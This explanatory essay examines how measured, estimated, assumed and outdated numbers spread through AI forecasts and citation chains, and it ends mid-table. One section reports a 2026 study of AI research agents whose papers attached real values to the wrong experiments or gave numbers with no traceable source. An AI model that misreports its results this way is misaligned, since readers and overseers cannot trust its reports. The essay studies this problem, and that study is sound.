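# How unverified numbers spread through AI forecasts

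## Measured, estimated and assumed numbers in an AI forecast

An AI forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do by a given date, or when it will reach a given capability. Some forecasts come from surveys of researchers or from prediction markets. For others, the forecaster collects figures on computing power, spending and the efficiency of training methods, extends the trends, and calculates the year in which they cross some threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, calls these calculations "compute-centric models". In early 2026, the models' central dates for artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) were in the 2030s.

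Anyone can redo the arithmetic in an AI forecast, but that doesn't check the inputs. A few of the inputs are measured, others are estimated from other figures, and the rest are assumed so that the calculation can run. Once they are copied into another forecast, all three kinds look the same.

### Where the inputs come from

A single model can contain measured, estimated and assumed numbers. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth by the research group Epoch AI, lists where its inputs come from in an appendix.

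A *measurement* is a value obtained by observing the quantity itself with a stated procedure. The rate at which AI chips wear out in GATE, 0.3 a year, traces back to failure records for the 18,688 graphics processors in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The processors lasted about 2.8 years on average. This is a measurement of Titan's processors between 2012 and 2019. Applying it to today's AI chips requires assuming that they fail at the same rate, and the Titan records cannot show whether they do.

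An *estimate* is a value inferred from other quantities, some of which may be guesses. GATE uses 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations for the largest training run to date, which is the figure for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. Epoch's researchers got this figure by combining two estimates, one based on the model's benchmark scores and the known relation between scores and computation, and the other based on details of the hardware.

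An *assumption* is a value that somebody chose so that a calculation could proceed, without evidence that determines it. For example, GATE includes an exponent for how steeply costs rise when the world tries to add computing capacity quickly. Epoch's researchers set it at 4 because they reasoned that chip factories are harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which they had chosen an exponent of 2. That reasoning supports an exponent above 2, but not 4 specifically.

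Assumptions can also concern the structure of a model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends only on the computing used for experiments, with no separate contribution from researchers' labour. The paper justifies this mainly by saying that it is plausible and keeps the model simple. The assumption also means the model cannot produce a runaway in which AI workers improve software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

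### Unverified, wrong, outdated, invented

An *unverified number* is one that people use but nobody has checked against the quantity it describes, whether or not it is right. One example is GATE's figure of 10^36.5 operations for the training compute needed to automate every task in the economy. Epoch's researchers took it as a rough central value from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors forecast. Nobody can check it yet because nobody has built a system that can do every task.

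One table for the GATE model gives the wrong default for a parameter that sets how much extra spending on software research speeds up progress. The table lists the default as 0.0625, which is outside the permitted range of 0.14 to 1. The accompanying text derives a default of 0.14, and the matching table for hardware has 0.0625 as the low end and 0.14 as the default, so somebody evidently swapped the two numbers in the software table. A later calculation in the appendix uses 0.14, so the error did not spread there.

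An outdated number was right, or at least reasonable, when somebody first wrote it down. GATE's figure for the largest training run, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, is now outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much.

An invented number is one that nobody measured, estimated or openly assumed. Suppose a speaker needs a growth rate for a slide, types "7x a year" and puts "studies find" in front of it. That number is invented even if someone later measures the rate and happens to get seven.

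### Compute and effective compute

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of internal values, often billions of them, using simple arithmetic. One *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, operations per second, which is a speed. (A footnote in GATE defines FLOP as operations per second, though the paper uses it for an amount.) An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A single H100 at full speed would need more than 1,500 years to perform the 5 × 10^25 FLOP of Gemini Ultra's training compute.

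Better methods let developers do more with the same amount of compute. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It can also be measured as the gain in capability at a fixed compute budget, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does in a second set of calculations. Forecasts of the kind described here use the first definition because it gives a simple multiplier.

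Researchers often state the multiplier as a halving time. If the required compute halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year. Ho and colleagues (2024) found a halving time of about 8 months for language models, or 2.8x a year. Later writers round this to 3x.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long report from Google DeepMind, gives that "3x a year" as the rate for image recognition and cites two studies. According to the summary in *GATE*, those studies found halving times of 16 months and about 9 months, which the formula converts to 1.7x and 2.5x a year. Neither is 3x, although the language-model result is close to it and the 9-month figure is very uncertain. The mismatch doesn't make 3x a bad number, but it shows why it is useful to record a number's *provenance*, meaning where it came from, how somebody obtained it and what others have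 done to it since, including rounding it.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. If methods have become ten times more efficient since that year, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^27 effective FLOP. In an early calculation of this sort, Hernandez and Brown estimated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the effective training compute available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. This combined a factor of 25 from efficiency with a factor of 300,000 from raw compute. They said they did not know how representative the 25 was of AI in general.

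The concept uses a single multiplier, though Epoch's researchers concede in GATE that an innovation might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and ten for a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the move from an older network design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gain they measured, on a logarithmic scale. Both changes improve efficiency more as compute grows. If so, part of what forecasters record as yearly algorithmic progress results from using more compute, and it would slow if growth in compute slowed.

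### From inputs to a date

Let R be the effective compute that the target requires, divided by the effective compute of today's largest run. Let g be the factor by which effective compute grows each year. After t years it has grown by g^t, and the forecast date arrives when g^t equals R. Taking logarithms gives

years = log10(R) / log10(g)

In an illustrative case, the target needs a trillion times today's effective compute, so R = 10^12. If effective compute grows 4x a year, log10(4) is about 0.6, so reaching the target takes 12 / 0.6, or about 20 years. At 10x a year, it takes 12 years. The table also shows the results for requirements ten times smaller and ten times larger.

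| Required growth, R | Years at 4x a year | Years at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 18.3 | 11 |
| 10^12 | 19.9 | 12 |
| 10^13 | 21.6 | 13 |

A tenfold error in R moves the date by only 1.7 years or 1 year, depending on the column. The choice between two growth rates, shown across each row, matters much more because it moves the date by seven to nine years.

Errors in R and g affect the forecast date differently. R is the ratio of the amount required to the amount available now. If either amount is off by a factor k, the date shifts by log10(k) / log10(g) years, however far away the target is. Using GATE's outdated figure for the largest run in this formula would make R ten times too large and, at 10x annual growth, the date one year too late.

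An error in g, the annual growth factor, compounds every year. Suppose growth is really 10x a year and the forecaster uses 4x. The forecast for reaching a thousand times today's level is then 5 years instead of 3. For a millionfold target it is 10 years instead of 6, and for a trillionfold target it is 20 instead of 12. As the target grows, the same error in g makes the forecast date two, four and then eight years too late.

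Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the same effect for technology costs and tested it on records for 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. In their model, the logarithm of cost drifts at a steady rate with random shocks on top. The forecast error at a horizon of τ years is then τ times the error in the estimated rate, plus the sum of the shocks. Its average square grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The τ term comes from the shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated rate, which becomes the larger problem once the horizon is longer than the record (τ greater than m). A twenty-year forecast from six years of data is well past that point, although it is an open question whether effective compute behaves like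 the cost of transistors or polystyrene.

Genewein and colleagues calculate g by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 1.5x from better hardware per dollar, 2.5x from rising investment, and 3x from algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, warning that the uncertainties compound and the true rate could be much higher or lower. The algorithmic factor is the least certain. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets about 1.6x with data and model size held fixed, while Genewein and colleagues cite a newer estimate of 6x. With their other two factors unchanged and R at 10^12, the date is 15.4 years away with 1.6x, 11.4 with 3x and 8.9 with 6x.

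One reused input thus produces a spread of six and a half years, and the published range is wider still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure only on models that match an existing capability level with less compute than any earlier model, which is a different quantity from progress at the frontier. Epoch AI judges in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

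An error in a level has a small effect on the forecast date only if the error is small in powers of ten. GATE allows the compute needed to automate all tasks to be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. That range of eight powers of ten moves the date by 8 years if compute grows 10x a year, and by 13 years if it grows 4x a year. A requirement this uncertain can distort a forecast as much as a bad growth rate.

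g may also change over time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly 6x a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects runs to reach the longest sensible length, about nine months, around 2027. A forecaster who uses the historical rate assumes that developers will then make up the difference with more chips, which they might not do.

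### Why forecasters reuse numbers

Hardly any forecaster has the resources to measure every number afresh. Finding the rate of algorithmic progress by experiment means training old models again, as Hernandez and Brown did. Even correcting existing data can be too much work. Farmer and Lafond wanted to adjust for quality, because a television set from one decade is not the same product as one from another, but they called the work involved "prohibitive". Dropping every doubtful series would have left them with little data. They instead repeated the analysis with parts of the data removed, and the basic results held.

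Forecasters also rely on estimates because some developers keep their figures secret. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for public figures on 62 AI systems and found none for the training compute of 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. An outsider who needs such a figure has to use someone else's estimate or do without.

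Reusing numbers also makes models easier to compare. If two models differ in their growth rates, requirements and structure, and their dates lie ten years apart, nobody can tell which difference caused the gap. If both use the same inputs, any remaining gap comes from their structure. Changing one input within a single model while holding the others fixed shows the forecast's *sensitivity* to that input. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to do this openly for the models that influence policy, and to compare the models' predictions with what happens.

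Borrowing a number is sound when it is used for the same quantity, under conditions close enough to the original ones, and reported with its uncertainty and source. A difference in quantity is easy to miss. For example, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also reports algorithmic progress of about 3x a year, but derives it from the prices of running finished models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The matching number does not by itself justify using that figure as a rate for training.

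How precise an estimate needs to be also depends on the conclusion it supports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on how governments might monitor AI training, takes its 3x-a-year estimate from Ho and colleagues, credits them, and calculates that a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. At 1.6x a year the answer would be 3,900 chips, and at 6x it would be 280. Any of these rates supports the report's conclusion that monitors will have to watch more and more of the world's computing power, or start by watching a great deal of it. A treaty that fixed its threshold at 1,000 chips would need a much more precise estimate.

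## How repeated citation makes a number look established

Each time a forecaster reuses a number, later readers can find it in one more document. Someone who looks it up may see it in a dozen places and reasonably conclude that a dozen people have checked it. *Evidence by citation* is the credibility a claim gains because people cite it often, even though the original source does not support it.

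Researchers also call this the Woozle effect. In A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh*, Pooh and Piglet hunt an imaginary animal, the Woozle, by following tracks around a clump of trees. The tracks are their own, so they multiply with every lap. Beverly Houghton coined the term in 1979, on a panel about research into violence against women, and the sociologist Richard Gelles described the mechanism a year later. One investigator reports a finding along with its limits, a second cites the finding without the limits, and others then cite both, treating the finding as generally true. This had happened to Gelles's own work, when other writers presented his small sample as though it were a large one.

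Circular reporting is narrower than evidence by citation because it requires a loop in which A publishes a claim, B repeats it, and A then cites B as independent confirmation. With evidence by citation, every reference may lead back to a real paper that lacks the finding. This can happen without anyone lying, whereas fabrication requires someone to make up a value and present it as a result.

Honest reuse can look the same to a reader who doesn't check the references. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of 3x a year, and its reference leads to the study that estimated it. If fifty more writers cited that study in the same way, they would add no evidence, but they would not mislead anyone about where the evidence is.

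### How a statement sheds its qualifiers

*Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's study of scientists in a Salk Institute laboratory in California, describes how the wording of scientific statements changes. It sorts statements into five types by how much qualification each still has. The example sentences in the table are illustrations, not quotations.

| Type | Kind of statement | The same number at that stage |
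|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture | Perhaps training methods become three times as efficient every year. |
| 2 | Claim with its uncertainty | A few models suggest a gain of about 3x a year, though the data are thin. |
| 3 | Claim credited to someone | One group estimates the gain at 3x a year. |
| 4 | Plain assertion | Training methods improve 3x a year. |
| 5 | Unspoken premise | A spreadsheet multiplies by 3. |

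Latour and Woolgar were describing how science normally works. Nobody attaches a reference to the boiling point of water, and research would stall if they did. But a statement can move down the table without any new evidence if a writer just leaves out a few words. Numbers in AI forecasts move towards the fifth type especially fast, because a calculation needs a bare value, and a caveat like "though the data are thin" is lost unless the modeller runs a range of values.

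Epoch's researchers borrowed a rough central value of 10^36.5 FLOP from Cotra for GATE. Suppose a consultant puts the figure on a slide and credits Epoch AI, leaving out both Cotra and the word "rough". A journalist who traces the figure will find a research group that does measure many things, and will have little reason to suspect that this number was an assumption. If ten reports copy the slide, a search will return about a dozen documents that all rest on one forecaster's judgement.

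Neil Weiner and Nicole Hala, of the Vera Institute of Justice, found a similar pattern in writing about human trafficking. They collected 114 estimates of how common trafficking was, from 45 publications published between 1990 and 2006. Only one of the publications cited original research. *Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications* traced claims about the number of physicians who die by suicide from citation to citation, and found no single primary source. Each chain of citations ended at a document that made the claim without a reference, one that did not appear to make it at all, or one that the researchers could not open.

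A number's source can also be easy to find but provide no evidence for it, as with the claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times the energy of a web search. Researchers who make new estimates may adjust them towards the published value, in which case the new work adds less support than it seems to.

### Greenberg's citation network

The most thorough study of this process, *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009), examines a claim about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. For years, papers on the disease stated that β amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers indexed in PubMed by October 2007 that addressed the claim, with 675 citations among them on this point. He recorded what each citation supported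 and which papers contained experimental data on the claim.

Ten papers reported primary data on the claim about β amyloid. Four supported it, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers went to the four supportive ones. The laboratory that produced those four also produced two of the critical papers, one of which it never cited again, although it cited other primary data on β amyloid 104 times.

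Later writers left out the critical results, though nobody had refuted them. Many may never have heard of those results because they relied on review articles. Greenberg counted citation paths, in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. About 95% of the paths ran through four reviews from a single research group, none of which contained new data on the claim.

Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The growth in paths is weaker evidence than the 94% to 6% split, because the number of possible paths rises steeply as any network grows. Greenberg also simulated a network in which every paper that made the claim acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. In that network, five of the six neglected papers became authorities by the same mathematical measure that had identified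 the supportive ones.

Greenberg traced how a hypothesis came to be cited as fact within this network. One experimental paper had proposed that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it but stated without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. In all, 27 papers made some version of this claim, with 37 citations in support. Nine of those citations were to papers that contained nothing about timing, and Greenberg calls these dead-end citations. Genewein and colleagues' figure of 3x a year for image recognition is a milder case, since the two studies they cite do at least cover the subject.

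Greenberg ran no experiments on whether β amyloid injures muscle, so his results are only about how that belief spread. He also had to judge what each passage meant. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data. Greenberg studied only one claim, which he chose because it mattered to patients.

A second case comes from surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 51 follow-up studies and the work they cite, in which surgeons who believed in the operation cited one another heavily. An article by Åberg and colleagues that questioned whether the operation works received two citations. These two networks show that the pattern can occur in a scientific literature, but not how common it is.

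### Six hundred citations of a five-sentence letter

The next number came from a real count. In January 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who had gone through the records of 39,946 hospital inpatients. Among the 11,882 who had received at least one narcotic, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it. The count covers what staff recorded during hospital stays, and Porter and Jick did not follow people who took the drugs for months at home.

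In 2017, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues counted 608 citations of the letter through 30 March of that year. Other letters from the same weeks had a median of 11. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article described the letter. More than 70% of the articles used it as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 of them, or 81%, did not mention that Porter and Jick's patients were in hospital. Citations rose noticeably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. One writer, quoted by CBS News, went further and described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

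A news report slightly changed the study's finding. According to The Washington Times (2017), the researchers found that 491 articles "did not accurately cite the letter". Leung and colleagues had counted articles that left out the hospital setting. That omission misleads only if the setting matters to the article's point, as it did for most of these articles.

The extent of the letter's harm is harder to establish. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that it was the key piece of literature in the manufacturers' campaign to convince doctors that addiction was not a concern. Becker, in an editorial for the *BMJ*, treats the episode as one of the reasoning errors that contributed to the opioid crisis. In 2007 the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk. Citation counts cannot separate the letter's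 influence from that of the marketing around it, but they do show that hundreds of authors used a result about inpatients to support claims about other people, in a field where peer review is routine and the source takes under a minute to read.

### How often citers read and report the source correctly

In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury of the University of California, Los Angeles, used misprints to look for signs that people had cited sources without reading them. They examined citations of a famous physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number. There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. That many people would not mistype a page number in the same way by chance.

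Simkin and Roychowdhury found only 45 distinct misprints among 196 misprinted citations of one paper, so most of the writers who misprinted it must have copied the reference from somebody else's list. If each distinct misprint had one originator, 45 writers made their own mistake and 151 copied one. Simkin and Roychowdhury gave those 45, or 23%, the benefit of the doubt and assumed they had read the paper. With a fuller model of how misprints spread, they estimated that about 20% of citers had read the original.

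That conclusion assumes that anyone who copies a reference has not read the paper, which can't be tested with misprints. Plenty of people read a paper and later paste the reference from another bibliography to save typing. The method also assumes that writers with misprinted references are typical of all the others. It estimates fairly directly how many writers took the reference from the original, but the share who read the paper could be much higher.

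A more direct approach is to compare what authors attribute to a source with what the source contains. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that did this for about 32,000 "quotations", meaning any claims credited to a source, with or without quotation marks. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Serious errors, usually claims that the source does not support at all, make up about half of these, or 8.0% of quotations. In one minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another 5.3% of quotations credited a finding to a review or other intermediary instead of the work that produced it, based on the 18 studies that counted such cases.

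In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) put the total error rate at 25.4%, based on 28 studies. The 2025 figure is lower mostly because the denominator changed, so the two figures alone give the false impression that authors became more careful. Many studies report how many references they checked but not how many claims cited them, and authors often cite one reference several times. For the 2025 analysis, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing counts using the average from studies that did report them, about 1.56 claims per reference. When they applied the same method to the 28 older studies, the error rate was 17.0%. They found no sign of improvement since the 1980s.

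The 16.9% may be too low, because studies that needed no such correction found 21.5% on average, against 12.7% for the corrected ones. A new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%, so the average can't be assumed to hold for writing about AI. *MyCites*, a proposal for flagging inaccurate citations, reports that Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology and found that in 7.2% of them the cited article did not support the statement in any way. That is close to the rate of serious citation errors in medicine.

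Even a modest error rate matters when a number is copied repeatedly. Suppose each step in a *citation chain*, the sequence of documents between a number's origin and its present use, has an independent 8% chance of introducing a serious error. After five steps, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.92^5, or 34%. A writer who takes the number directly from the original has only one step, and so an 8% chance of error.

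### Singer's test: the thefts of heroin addicts

When a number's original source is missing or useless, a reader can sometimes still check the number against a larger total that must include it. Max Singer did this in "The Vitality of Mythical Numbers" (*The Public Interest*, 1971). At the time, officials and researchers commonly said heroin addicts in New York City stole between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of property a year. The usual calculation assumed 100,000 addicts who each spent $30 a day on heroin, or about $1.1 billion a year in total. Because a dealer in stolen goods pays perhaps a quarter of their value, the addicts would have to steal more than $4 billion worth.

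Each step sounds plausible. Singer instead asked how much property all thieves in the city stole, since addicts can't have stolen more than that.

- Shops in New York sold about $15 billion worth of goods a year. Singer allowed 1% for shoplifting, which gave $150 million.
- The city had about 2.5 million households. If burglars broke into one in five every year and took $200 each time, they got $100 million.
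- If robbers took $100 from one New Yorker in ten every year, that added about $80 million.

The total is $330 million, assuming addicts committed every shoplifting, burglary and mugging in the city. Singer thought $250 million was a better guess for addicts alone, and that even this might be high. The common claim was therefore roughly ten times too large.

Singer admitted that his own inputs were guesses too, but the comparison works because the gap is so large. Even if he had doubled every line, his total would have been $660 million, far below $2 billion. The test shows that at least one input to the popular calculation was badly off, but not whether it was the number of addicts, the cost of the habit or the share they paid for by stealing.

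The claim survived because nobody who repeated it had a reason to test it. Peter Reuter returned to the subject in the same magazine in 1984 and argued that many people had an interest in keeping drug statistics high, but nobody had much interest in keeping them accurate. This may apply to forecasts too, when a striking growth rate helps someone raise money or win an argument.

### Internet traffic doubling every 100 days

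In the late 1990s, telecommunications executives, analysts and journalists said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The United States Department of Commerce repeated the claim in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998). At that rate, traffic would grow by a factor of about 12.6 (2^3.65) every year.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, gathered the available data in a series of papers that began in 1998. For the years up to 1994, they could use measurements from the publicly funded backbone of the American internet. After that, private carriers ran the network and published little, so Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate. They put traffic on the American backbones at about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 and about 1,500 at the end of 1996, which is nearly tenfold growth a year, or a doubling roughly every 110 days. Their estimates were 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes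 a month for the end of 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 for the end of 2000. Over those last three years, traffic only about doubled each year.

The famous number was close to the truth for two unusual years, but people kept repeating it after growth had slowed, so it was outdated rather than invented. Odlyzko traced much of the repetition to WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest backbones. Outsiders had reason to think the company knew how fast traffic was growing, and they couldn't easily see its data.

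Traffic would multiply a thousandfold in 2.7 years if it grew 12.6x a year, but would take ten years at 2x. A company that laid cable for the faster rate would have had most of it unused.

A test like Singer's would have exposed the problem. If traffic had grown 12.6-fold each year from 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, more than a thousand times Coffman and Odlyzko's highest estimate. Even with a generous estimate of 150 million Americans online by then, each would have accounted for about 250 gigabytes a month. Most people still connected by telephone, and a 56-kilobit modem running nonstop transfers about 18 gigabytes a month, so each user would have needed about fourteen of them.

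### Misplaced numbers in papers by AI agents

Language models now do some of the copying. Baethge and Jergas point out that a model that depends on the written record may pass on the misquotations in it, though it might also help find them. A model that writes a report can also introduce its own errors. A preprint from October 2026 suggests that the common diagnosis of these errors, that the model "made the number up", is often wrong.

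In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers to fifteen recent scientific articles. The agents ran their own experiments, mostly simulations, and the benchmark's creators released all the agents' files. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked whether such failures came from agents reporting numbers that no experiment produced or putting real results in the wrong place.

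The researchers drew 18 submissions and sampled numbers from them, up to 22 from each paper in a first round and nine from each in a second. A number qualified only if it had a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits, because a bare "3" matches too many things to be traceable. The researchers had written a program to link each number to the result it describes. To get enough cases to test it, they took about 40% of the sample from numbers that the program had linked with confidence. As a result, the sample was not representative of the papers.

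Human annotators then labelled 256 numbers without seeing the program's verdicts. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results, and another 158 were traceable to the right experiment. The remaining 53 were unsupported. For 47 of them (89%), the value existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The annotators found no source for the other six.

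To correct for the sampling, Alfaqeeh and colleagues treated the eligible numbers in each paper as two groups, those the program had linked and those it had not. They weighted each sampled number by the size of its group divided by how many numbers they had sampled from that group. If they sampled ten numbers from a group of 200, for example, each counted as 20. With these weights, the share of misplaced values among unsupported numbers falls from 89% to 81%.

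The drop implies that the six numbers without a source came from more thinly sampled groups and carried, on average, about 1.8 times the weight of the misplaced ones. With only six, labeling one or two of them differently could shift the 81% noticeably, so the finding that misplaced values outnumber missing ones is more reliable than the exact percentage. An agent may have calculated a value and never saved it, or taken it from earlier literature, so a missing source does not prove that the number was invented.

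Many of the misplaced numbers are mistakes a tired human might make. An agent reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as the average of several. Others are stranger. One paper reported that a method increased the number of operations in a quantum circuit by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the duration of a computing step in seconds.

A plain search for the value misses most errors like these. It found a match for 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers, nearly as high a rate as for the correct ones. Another language model, which saw the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced values. The researchers' own program, which also compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files, wrongly accepted seven of the 53. It accepts so few because its criteria are strict, but in the second round of labelling, 19 of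 the 31 numbers it didn't confirm were traceable.

The results come from a single benchmark, and both annotators were on the research team. They agreed closely on the 48 numbers they both labelled, after the first annotator revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules. The agents were copying from their own files, and nobody yet knows whether the proportions would be similar for an agent that gathers growth rates and compute figures from other people's papers. Someone checking that agent's work would need to confirm that the cited page gives 3x for the same quantity, not just that "3x" appears on it.

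## Figures that lose their scope: energy per chatbot query

According to a widely repeated claim, one question to ChatGPT uses about 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so 3 Wh would run a 10-watt bulb for 18 minutes. Outsiders can't measure how much energy a ChatGPT query uses because only OpenAI and its suppliers have access to the servers. The claim instead came from a remark about money, a 2009 blog post and a model of OpenAI's costs, and later writers left out the conditions attached to all three.

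### From a remark about cost to 3 watt-hours

The "ten times" figure goes back to February 2023, when John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The Reuters story, which Inquirer Business ran as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), is about expense and profit margins. Hennessy expected the cost to fall quickly and called it "a couple year problem at worst".

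Chips account for much of the cost of an AI response, so a tenfold difference in cost doesn't imply a tenfold difference in energy. The cost ratio was also uncertain. The same story cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that a Google search costs about 0.2 cents. Two weeks earlier, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that a ChatGPT query costs 0.36 cents, less than twice as much, although the two estimates may count different costs.

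The much older figure for a search dates from January 2009, when Google (2009) responded to a claim that a typical search produced 7 grams of carbon dioxide. Google said the average search used 0.0003 kilowatt-hours (0.3 Wh), including work done beforehand such as building the search index. Google could have measured this on its own servers, but it published no method. Silicon UK (2009) quotes a Google executive saying the company's engineers "crunched the numbers".

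In a commentary for the journal *Joule* in October 2023, Alex de Vries combined Hennessy's factor of ten with Google's 0.3 Wh to get "approximately 3 Wh per LLM interaction". Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues traced the estimate to those two figures in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025). They point out that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI or with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, and that search engines have changed their methods since 2009.

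De Vries also reached 2.9 Wh by starting from SemiAnalysis's cost model. In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) assumed that ChatGPT had 13 million daily users who each received 15 responses, for a total of 195 million responses a day. They also assumed a model with 175 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and 2,000 tokens per response. A token is a unit of text, about three-quarters of a word on average. From these and other assumptions, they calculated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips. They invited readers to challenge the assumptions.

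De Vries multiplied the number of servers by their maximum power, 6.5 kilowatts each:

3,617 × 6.5 kW × 24 hours ≈ 564,000 kWh a day

564,000 kWh / 195 million responses ≈ 2.9 Wh

He gave this as an upper limit, since servers don't always draw their maximum power. The power rating comes from the manufacturer, and everything else in the calculation is an assumption or follows from one.

The assumed response length of 2,000 tokens soon looked doubtful. In a follow-up article, SemiAnalysis reported about 350 tokens per response in 84 real examples from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. If energy rises in proportion to length, using 350 tokens would have reduced the estimate from 2.9 Wh to about 0.5 Wh, although Bing's responses may have been shorter than ChatGPT's.

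### Three institutions and one number

In 2024, the comparison appeared in reports on electricity demand by the American non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the bank Goldman Sachs and the International Energy Agency (IEA). News stories then named these institutions as the source. The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credits EPRI with the 2.9 and 0.3 Wh, and both EPRI and Goldman Sachs with the ten-times claim. Gizmodo credits the IEA with the same two figures. Someone who compared these stories could take the citations of three respected institutions as evidence for the claim, because none of the stories mentions Hennessy, the 2009 blog post or the assumed 2,000 tokens.

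Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for the search "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the ten-times claim, and another 22 gave other precise figures, which they think probably came from the same estimate. They report that none of these 75 articles mentioned uncertainty or cited a source. Only five of the 100 called for caution or more transparency. A search for that phrase favours articles that contain an energy figure, so the 53% does not describe coverage of AI in general.

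Some writers name a source, but the name may not help much. Trindade Pereira (2025), in a Euronews report that Luccioni and colleagues cite as an example, attributes the 2.9 Wh to EPRI. So does Gilbert (2025) in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, a post for the University of Cambridge that argues against worrying about personal use. Gilbert calculates that an hour of oven use takes as much electricity as 1,379 messages to ChatGPT. A calculation built on a guessed number of users cannot be precise to four digits. Later in the post he cites a newer estimate of 0.3 Wh, which would raise the number of messages to more than 13,000.

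### Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) gives the newer estimate. It uses GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, as the reference and calculates the energy from the amount of arithmetic the model does to generate a response.

| Input | Value | Basis | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
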